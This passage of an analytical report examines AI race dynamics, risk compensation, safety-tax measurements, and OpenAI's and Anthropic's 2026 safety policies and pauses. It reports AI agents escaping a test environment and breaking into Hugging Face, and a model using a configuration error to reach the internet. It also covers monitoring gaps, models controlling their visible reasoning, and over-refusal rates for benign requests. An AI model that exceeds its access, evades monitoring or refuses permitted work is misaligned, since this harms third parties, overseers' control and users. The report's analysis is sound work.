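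#### What this suggests about risk information

These results are a reason to study where danger begins. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain a slower pace partly because they know exactly how capable a system can be before it becomes dangerous. If AI developers knew only that the danger began somewhere within a wide range, each could tell itself that its own next step would probably make little difference.

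Better information might also have no effect until it is very good. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100–200 to 140–160 removed four fifths of the uncertainty, and more students kept their pledges, but it saved no groups. AI evaluations could likewise improve a great deal before they changed what competitors do. AI developers are in a harder position than most of these students because nobody can give them reliable odds for each possible threshold.

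The severity of a disaster can still affect whether people cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg made the loss uncertain but kept its average at €15. In their model, a loss of €95 or more would make cooperation an equilibrium even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Tan's opposite result depends on the assumption that holding back can't prevent the disaster.

Knowing the threshold can also encourage people to go right up to it. Groups that knew both numbers bought 151 chips on average, almost exactly the minimum. That was sensible in a game with a guaranteed threshold, but AI developers who trusted a precise estimate would have no safety margin if the estimate was too optimistic.

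The game leaves out rivalry, an important part of the AI race. No student gained from doing better than the others, so enmity, as defined here, was zero. Precise information was enough for most groups when their only obstacle was the temptation to rely on others. Developers that also wanted to beat each other would have another reason to take risks, so knowing the threshold might not be enough for them.

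### Car safety rules

Outside the laboratory, the best-known claim about risk compensation concerns American cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the federal government began to require safety features such as seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in a 1975 paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*.

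In 1975, Peltzman concluded that car safety rules had left the overall highway death rate unchanged. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes this as the result he could put forward "most confidently". He argued that safety features protected people inside cars, but that drivers responded by taking more risks, and the extra deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists cancelled the gain. Economists now call this kind of response the Peltzman effect. His longer study from that year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, more cautiously describes the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

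Peltzman used national trends in deaths, which also depend on incomes, alcohol, drivers' ages and many other factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, then tested more directly whether safer cars make drivers reckless, using records of 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. If they do, cars that meet the standards should hit more pedestrians and cyclists than other cars do. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, Robertson found that the standards were associated with far fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. He estimated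 the overall reduction at about 37,000 deaths.

Robertson's data are more detailed and bear more directly on the question, so Peltzman's finding of a complete offset looks doubtful for ordinary drivers, though some may still have taken more risks. But people on public roads mostly aren't trying to beat one another, so we can't infer much from a weak response among them about how competitors would behave.

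### Racing drivers

Motor racing is a better comparison, because a driver who takes more risks may gain a place. Racing data also avoid many of the problems with national accident data. NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organization, decides which safety equipment its drivers must use. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), Russell Sobel said that he and his co-author could in effect compare the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars became safer.

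Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR accident reports from 1972 to 1993 in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). According to *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they found that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. They also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, to check that the result didn't come from changes in who was racing. These drivers also had more accidents as the cars became safer.

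Injuries still fell. If a crash becomes 10% less likely to injure the driver and the number of crashes rises by 2%, injuries fall by about 8%, so drivers gave up about a fifth of the benefit. That is much less than in the simple contest models, where competitors give up all of it, even though the drivers were competing hard and the rules gave everyone the same protection.

In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied a later change in NASCAR, the introduction of the HANS device, a restraint that keeps a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. They treated the change as a natural experiment and compared races before and after it. Accidents became more frequent, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to Econlib. The additional accidents increased the danger to spectators and pit crews.

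This is probably the most worrying result for AI. The head restraint protected only the drivers, who decided how much risk to take. They benefited greatly, but people who had no head restraint and no say in that decision were worse off.

Formula One drivers seem to have given up much more of the benefit. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that the safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

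Potter also found a larger response to changes that made accidents less deadly than to safety changes in general. A theoretical distinction by Hoy and Polborn may help explain this. A seat belt reduces the harm from a crash, so it always gives a driver less reason to be careful. Better brakes reduce the chance of a crash, which can make a driver less careful, but they also make paying attention more effective, which can make a driver more careful. If the same applies to AI, a method for limiting the damage from a failure would be more likely to make developers less careful than a method for preventing failures.

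It isn't clear why the offset was complete in Formula One and only about a fifth in NASCAR. The cars, periods and safety measures were all different. The Formula One estimate of no change on average also rests on ten years of racing with few deaths, so it could easily have missed a moderate rise or fall. Together, the studies suggest that partial compensation among competitors is likely and complete compensation is possible. None of them found that better protection increased the total harm to the drivers themselves.

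### What a private risk leaves out

Racing drivers who take corners too fast mostly endanger themselves. This gives them a reason for restraint that is weaker when rivals and the public share the harm. Using data on ordinary driving, *The Effects of Varying Safety Conditions on the External Costs of Driving* (Traynor, 1994) estimated that safer driving conditions reduce the accident costs drivers bear themselves by more than the costs they impose on others. A study that counts only injured drivers can therefore make a safety measure look better than it is.

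Sharing a risk doesn't necessarily change the proportion of a safety improvement that competitors give up. Suppose that in the worked contest example, a disaster destroys only the winner's prize and leaves the loser with 1 − *e*. The equilibrium risk is then *e*/3 instead of *e*/(2 + *e*). With *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 20% to 17%, because a developer that loses is now safe from its rival's mistakes and has less reason to compete hard to win. But safety knowledge, θ, appears in neither formula, so competitors below the performance ceiling would fully offset a proportional safety insight in both cases.

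In this example, making the risk private lowers the level of risk but doesn't change the offset. If this holds more generally, the partial offset in NASCAR is some evidence against complete cancellation in AI. Hoy and Polborn find a sharper difference in players' welfare. A better safety technology always benefits players who don't affect each other, but when each player depends on the others' caution, a technology that makes everyone less careful can leave everyone worse off.

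Racing drivers also get frequent feedback. Each season has many crashes, so drivers can see how much a new restraint protects them and adjust how much risk they take. AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way, but not from a disaster that ended the race. They would have to estimate how much an insight had reduced the risk of such a disaster. If they overestimated the reduction, they could add more risk than the insight had removed, even if they meant to give up only a fifth of its benefit.

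Caution can also fade when nothing goes wrong. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40%, presumably because the change made drivers nervous. *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* reports that claims were back to normal after six weeks and that road deaths returned to their old level within two years. By 2015, NASCAR's top three series had not had a death since 2001, and the paper counts only eight full-time drivers in 2015, in a field of more than 43, who had been racing in 2001.

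## Measurements of what safety costs in current AI systems

The contest models assume that a developer has to give up performance to make its system safer. Researchers can test this assumption directly on AI systems. In tests since 2025, some methods of safety training badly damaged an AI model's ability to reason, while others barely reduced performance.

In this research, "safety tax" or "alignment tax" usually means a drop in test scores. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trace the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as the fall in a model's average score on reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall. For example, a drop from 80% to 74% is a tax of six points.

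This definition compares a model with an earlier version of it. For a developer in a race, the more important comparison is with the model it could have built by spending the same time and chips on performance alone. If a developer mixes maths problems into its safety training, scores may hold steady, but training on the maths problems alone might have raised them.

### Test scores before and after safety training

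Most of the recent work concerns reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two sets of responses, one with long reasoning and the other with a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal. Xie and colleagues repeated the short-refusal training on a smaller model, and Sun and colleagues tried a more elaborate method on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

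| Model | Safety training | Reasoning accuracy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 63.4% | 39.6% |
| s1.1-32B | Long reasoning | 56.3% | 69.2% |
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 32.5% | 99.2% |
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| s1.1-7B | Short refusals, reworded by the model | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 73.4% | 60.8% |
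| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.8% | 94.3% |

The three groups used different tests, so only rows for the same model are comparable. (Sun and colleagues print 65.8% for the untrained model's safety, but the individual scores in their table average 60.8%.)

The first three rows look like the downward-sloping curve in the models, since each gain in safety comes with a loss of accuracy. But accuracy can also fall without any gain in safety. When Huang and colleagues gave the long-reasoning training to another model, LIMO32B, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by eight points and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

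Xie and colleagues suspected that much of the damage came from training a model on text that other models or people had written. They had s1.1-7B reword the safety examples and then trained it on the results. The loss of accuracy shrank from 39 points to 9. This is close to a safety insight as defined here, but safety fell slightly. On a test that uses tricks to get around a model's refusals, the safety score was 91% with the reworded examples and 99% with the originals.

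At each step of training, Sun and colleagues' method calculates one adjustment that would make the model safer and another that would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning. It trains the model on maths and coding problems at the same time.

The half-point gain in accuracy isn't evidence that safety training makes a model smarter. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, and the trained model solved one more of them than before. Without that problem, the model's average would have fallen by about 0.2 points. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell by three points, and a much larger model that received similar training lost 1.3 points on a comparable test. The tax was close to zero, at least by the before-and-after definition.

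These experiments suggest that a large tax can be a sign of crude training, and that the tax from one method is a poor guide to the lowest tax a developer could achieve. They don't show how large the tax is at leading companies, which have more data and can try many more methods.

Safeguards against hacking are supposed to make a model worse at hacking, so a lower score on cybersecurity tests can be an intended result rather than a side effect. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but about equally good with them.

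### Refused requests

A model can keep its test scores and still become less useful because it refuses legitimate requests. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model in Sun and colleagues' study refused 4.7% of requests in three tests that use harmless questions that look dangerous. After training, it refused 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%, almost five times the original rate. The same method had lowered this model's reasoning accuracy by less than one point.

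Refusing more doesn't necessarily make a model safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones.

A model like Airavata is well below the safety-performance curve, so it has room to improve on both measures. Developers of models that already do best on both may still have to accept more false refusals to prevent more harmful answers.

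Safety measures can also block specialists' harmless requests far more often than an average refusal rate suggests. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests in the company's tests, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, and those refusals were mainly on subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested separate filters that screen a model's conversations. These wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test but 26% of those from a harder, graduate-level one. Larger filters generally made fewer mistakes at the same level of protection.

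*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar problem when it asked models to screen biological sequences.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |

Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences almost six times as often as Opus 4.8, but the difference in toxin refusals is small enough to be due to chance. The choice between these models matters far more to a biologist than their average refusal rates suggest.

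Developers can reduce this tradeoff by giving different customers different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company releases in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its filters still block some benign requests. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available directly only to vetted users.

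Filters can also improve quickly. Fable 5, the previous version, passed some biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these switches by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives for cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets all users search for software vulnerabilities. The 60% figure therefore combines better filters, which lift the safety-performance curve, with permission for more uses, which may only move the developer along it.

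Refusal rates don't measure what a refusal costs the developer. A refusal counts the same whether a user gets past it in a minute by rewording the question or a laboratory can't do its work and may switch to a competitor.

### Computing power and delay

Safety training can require very little computing. Huang and colleagues' training on short refusals took 10 minutes on eight chips, and their training with long reasoning took 15. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples could train a model to refuse effectively, perhaps because it could already recognize harmful requests. These figures exclude the researchers' time and failed experiments, which probably cost a company far more than the final training run.

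Some safeguards also use computing power every time the system runs. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) added a step in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, reason about safety before acting and may refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks without this step and over 90% with it, while still completing 93% and 99% of harmless tasks, respectively. Completion rates don't measure the computing power used for the extra reasoning, which could matter to a company that runs millions of tasks a day.

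Delay is harder to measure, because outsiders rarely know when a company would have released a model if it had skipped the safety work. Safeguards can also shorten a delay. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Without those safeguards, a cautious company might have held its model back. How much a delay harms a developer depends on how close its rivals are.

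### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers and automated monitors can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. This safeguard is unusual because it comes from a technique for improving performance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that standard AI architectures can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down.

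Making a model's reasoning easier to read may slightly reduce its performance. When DeepSeek trained a small reasoning model, the reasoning increasingly mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rewarding the model for sticking to one language left its maths scores about the same and slightly lowered its coding scores.

Readable text is useful to a monitor only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured this mainly by adding hints to questions and checking whether a second model could tell from the reasoning when a hint had changed the answer. Their score multiplies the share of such cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that is right 80% of the time on each kind of case gets a score of 0.64.

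Xiong and colleagues found that this score often rose early in ordinary training for maths, coding or science, without any reward for openness. These gains depended on the training data and often stopped or reversed later. Models that improved most at their tasks weren't reliably easier to monitor, and training with longer reasoning could improve performance but hold back monitorability.

When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of instruction-following training after general training, the best monitorability score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for another. However, models trained only to follow instructions didn't show the steady gains in general capability that most other training produced. A developer might therefore have to use computing power for monitorability that could have gone toward performance.

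Models' reasoning may not remain easy to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models that reason in internal numerical states instead of words would be harder to inspect. If such models performed better, developers would have to give up some performance to keep reasoning readable. Capable models may also learn to control what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at doing this, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

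### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known safety technique with commercial value is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then uses its predictions as the reward for training the first model. Alignment researchers helped develop RLHF to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

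RLHF also made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions, according to work by Lin and colleagues described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). People nevertheless found the resulting chatbots much easier to use, so lower test scores can accompany improvements that attract customers.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what it does, and that researchers had to make this basic approach work before they could study its harder problems. He says RLHF research can be good for safety when it addresses real alignment problems, but doesn't claim that all of it is.

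Christiano also doubted that RLHF had added much to companies' income. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could solve many of the obvious problems. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The commenter gave RLHF most of the credit for this.

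The $10 billion figure is a guess, and ChatGPT's simple chat interface and free access may also have contributed to its success. Even if RLHF was essential, alignment researchers may not have changed much by developing it. Another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good anyway. In that case, the early research sped up the race only by the time the team would have taken to catch up. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without that research.

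The case of RLHF shows that alignment research can produce something companies want for commercial reasons. It is much weaker evidence of risk compensation, since developers could have invested more because chatbots had become more profitable. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a system it considered too dangerous, then releasing it once RLHF reduced the danger. Even then, the effect on total risk would be unclear, because making a chatbot polite and helpful doesn't necessarily make a disaster less likely.

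### What the models predict for each kind of safety work

Filters that block legitimate biology requests, long tests before release and tight limits on AI agents usually reduce performance. The contest models predict that developers will do too little of this safety work when they share the risk of a disaster, so a rule that binds every developer helps most with these measures. A discovery that reduces this performance loss also helps, unless developers respond by taking enough extra risk to cancel the safety gain.

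Safety training with almost no tax, like Sun and colleagues' method on reasoning tests, should spread without a rule requiring it, since developers lose little by adopting it. But wide adoption doesn't guarantee lower total risk. In the worked contest example, using new safety knowledge carried no tax, yet developers below the ceiling turned all of it into performance. A safety tax of zero lets a developer make the same model safer without losing performance, but risk compensation depends on which model the developer builds next.

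Developers will also adopt safety work that raises performance, such as RLHF, especially when customers pay for reliability. But this work also raises the performance ceiling, possibly by enough to increase total risk. In the worked example with *e* = 1, an insight that raised safety knowledge θ from 4 to 6 but also raised the ceiling from 1 to 1.8 would increase risk from 25% to 30%. For developers already at the ceiling, such work lowers risk only if it increases safety knowledge by a larger percentage than achievable performance.

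A technique can also move from one group to another. Readable reasoning currently accompanies high performance, so developers have a commercial reason to keep it. If AI systems that reason without words became clearly better, the contest models predict that competing developers would tend to switch to them, even if they would all prefer to keep readable reasoning as a safeguard.

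## What AI developers did when rivals moved or dangers came to light

In the race models, a developer's caution depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this dependence into their safety policies. Since July 2026 they have also delayed work on new AI models for safety reasons, and these decisions can be compared with the policies and the race models.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

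OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, sets two capability thresholds for models. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and the policy also requires safeguards during its development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

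When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added a clause about rivals, which it described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promises in that case to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
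- check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day. How much the promises restrain OpenAI depends on the kind of danger. In Polborn's model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted system. Once a rival had released such a system, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards almost to the rival's level without increasing the overall risk, so its promise about overall risk would not prevent this. If harms add up across systems, as those from separate cyberattacks do, any loosening increases the total, and the promise restrains OpenAI more.

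OpenAI promised to stay more protective, so it could lower its standards after a reckless rival did, but not below the rival's. If every developer kept to the same clause, standards would fall only after somebody had broken it. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its main announcements about its most dangerous model in August and September 2026, so nobody knows how it would work in practice. The company is rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but no new version seems to have appeared by the end of November.

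Anthropic changed its policy more sharply. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this approach in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

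Anthropic's main justification is that it faces a collective action problem. It argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, so if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead.

The old commitment was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by one of the people who pushed for the change, points to language in earlier versions that let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It also acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. The change still matters because Anthropic had to rewrite its policy in public to escape the old commitment, whereas it can now continue development without a significant lead and still comply.

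A rule that depends on having a lead protects least when developers are evenly matched, which is when the race is most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Anthropic had a significant lead, because companies often keep their most capable models private for a while. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, but version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

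Making restraint depend on rivals can make sense. It sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but each firm there also holds back for as long as its rival does. In its clause, OpenAI tells rivals what it may do if they are reckless but doesn't offer extra restraint if they are careful.

Other companies have made conditional promises too. One of the elements listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Most of these measures are voluntary, so a company can change its commitments when it thinks competition makes them too burdensome, as Anthropic did.

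### OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, but that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

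OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the runs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

A second warning followed on August 7. Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach, did well enough in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

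The decision on Astra is the clearest case of risk information slowing a developer. OpenAI had set the threshold almost 16 months earlier, and it acted when tests suggested that a model might have crossed it. It confirmed only later, on September 1, that Astra was at the Critical level.

On August 18, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced further delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

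OpenAI had also extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimated that this monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Test scores don't capture this kind of safety tax, because it falls on research as well as on the finished product.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The table lists the main delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between August and November.

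| Company | What it delayed | Length of delay | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To strengthen security and monitoring after the July breach |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | To test safeguards and gather evidence that the model behaved well |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | To strengthen security after a model reached the internet |
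| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | To meet its safety standards |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next generation of models | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | As a precaution |

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and to fix the weaknesses they found. It then resumed training with no access to the live internet. During the pause it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to be a "safety case", a structured argument based on evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

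Most of this account comes from OpenAI, though outsiders have checked part of it. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

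#### What explains the pauses

OpenAI slowed down without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. The July breach put OpenAI itself at risk of losing customers, facing lawsuits and attracting new regulation, because everyone could see that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its slowdown does not necessarily contradict the simplest race models, in which a developer that holds back alone mainly helps its competitors, because those models concern disasters that harm everyone.

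Companies have a strong self-interest in preventing accidents that others can trace to them. OpenAI's response to the breach is therefore only weak evidence that it would slow down for a danger it shared with its rivals that had not yet caused visible harm. The decision to slow Astra is somewhat better evidence, because Astra hadn't attacked anyone. But a customer's use of Astra in a serious cyberattack would still have hurt OpenAI in particular.

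It is also hard to say which information led OpenAI to act. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". But Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had also told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made them more urgent. The breach and the Astra results came within about a month of each other, and we can't observe what OpenAI would have done after only one of the two warnings, or neither.

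The pauses were short compared with the length of a development race. The two training stoppages lasted 25 days in total, and some smaller-scale work continued during the first. By comparison, Gan's common rule would lengthen the takeoff period by more than four years. A short pause can still be worthwhile if it gives a developer time to fix a known problem, and OpenAI appears to have used the time that way.

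### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026, between OpenAI's two training stoppages, Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing frontier AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI were among the leaders who soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

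A rival could agree with the essay without giving anything up. Anthropic also made a more specific pledge, which was to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness makes restraint easier to sustain.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. The Accord came too late to have caused OpenAI's pauses, the last of which was nearly over. But it was part of a wider public debate about whether AI companies could be trusted to police themselves, which gave them a reason to look careful as well as be careful.

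#### What became of the evaluators

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect it.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short pilots. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

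Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. They have inside knowledge of the company but also reasons to be critical of it. The terms still give the evaluators some independence. For example, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

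The more important limitation for the race is that the evaluators will study only the models' behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards. Their work could make the models safer, but Anthropic and Google won't learn from it how fast OpenAI is advancing. It therefore does little to reassure a rival that is deciding whether it can slow down without falling behind.

In a separate step that comes closer to this, OpenAI in November published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a possible common yardstick for progress. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains that models get from reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures,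 because they come from OpenAI's internal code, so they are hardly enough for rivals to base mutual restraint on.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

OpenAI's training pause ended on October 1. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and raise its alignment standards before training began. Anthropic was also moving dozens of employees from developing new models to security, monitoring and safeguards, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

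This delay doesn't look like a direct response to OpenAI's pauses. It did not overlap with either of OpenAI's training pauses, and Amodei said that no safety incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. If he is right, it is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a leading developer will accept a delay before something goes wrong. Anthropic chose to delay while a major rival was training again, and the reported lead condition did not oblige it to stop unless it was well ahead.

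Anthropic also had other reasons to show restraint. It had recently gone public, and Amodei published proposals for laws on the pace of AI development on the same day. A voluntary delay made those proposals more credible. The company had already promised in a roadmap of October 19 to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

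Anthropic's share price rose 8% around the time of the announcement. This suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors, though it doesn't show that they liked it, since many things move share prices. The rise is some evidence against the idea that investors immediately punish any developer that slows down, but a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause.

Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI made its own proposal for common standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason. With common standards, developers could be careful without falling behind rivals. OpenAI also complained that it had to make decisions like the pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable safeguards.

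That complaint fits the race models well. Both companies have said that restraint puts them at a disadvantage unless others share it, and both have slowed down briefly anyway. The record so far suggests that developers will accept delays of a few weeks on their own, but neither company has tested whether it would accept one long enough to lose its place in the race.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

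OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after several weeks of delay. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release began, the company said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

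OpenAI had strengthened several safeguards in the meantime. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authorization. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people working on cyber defence.

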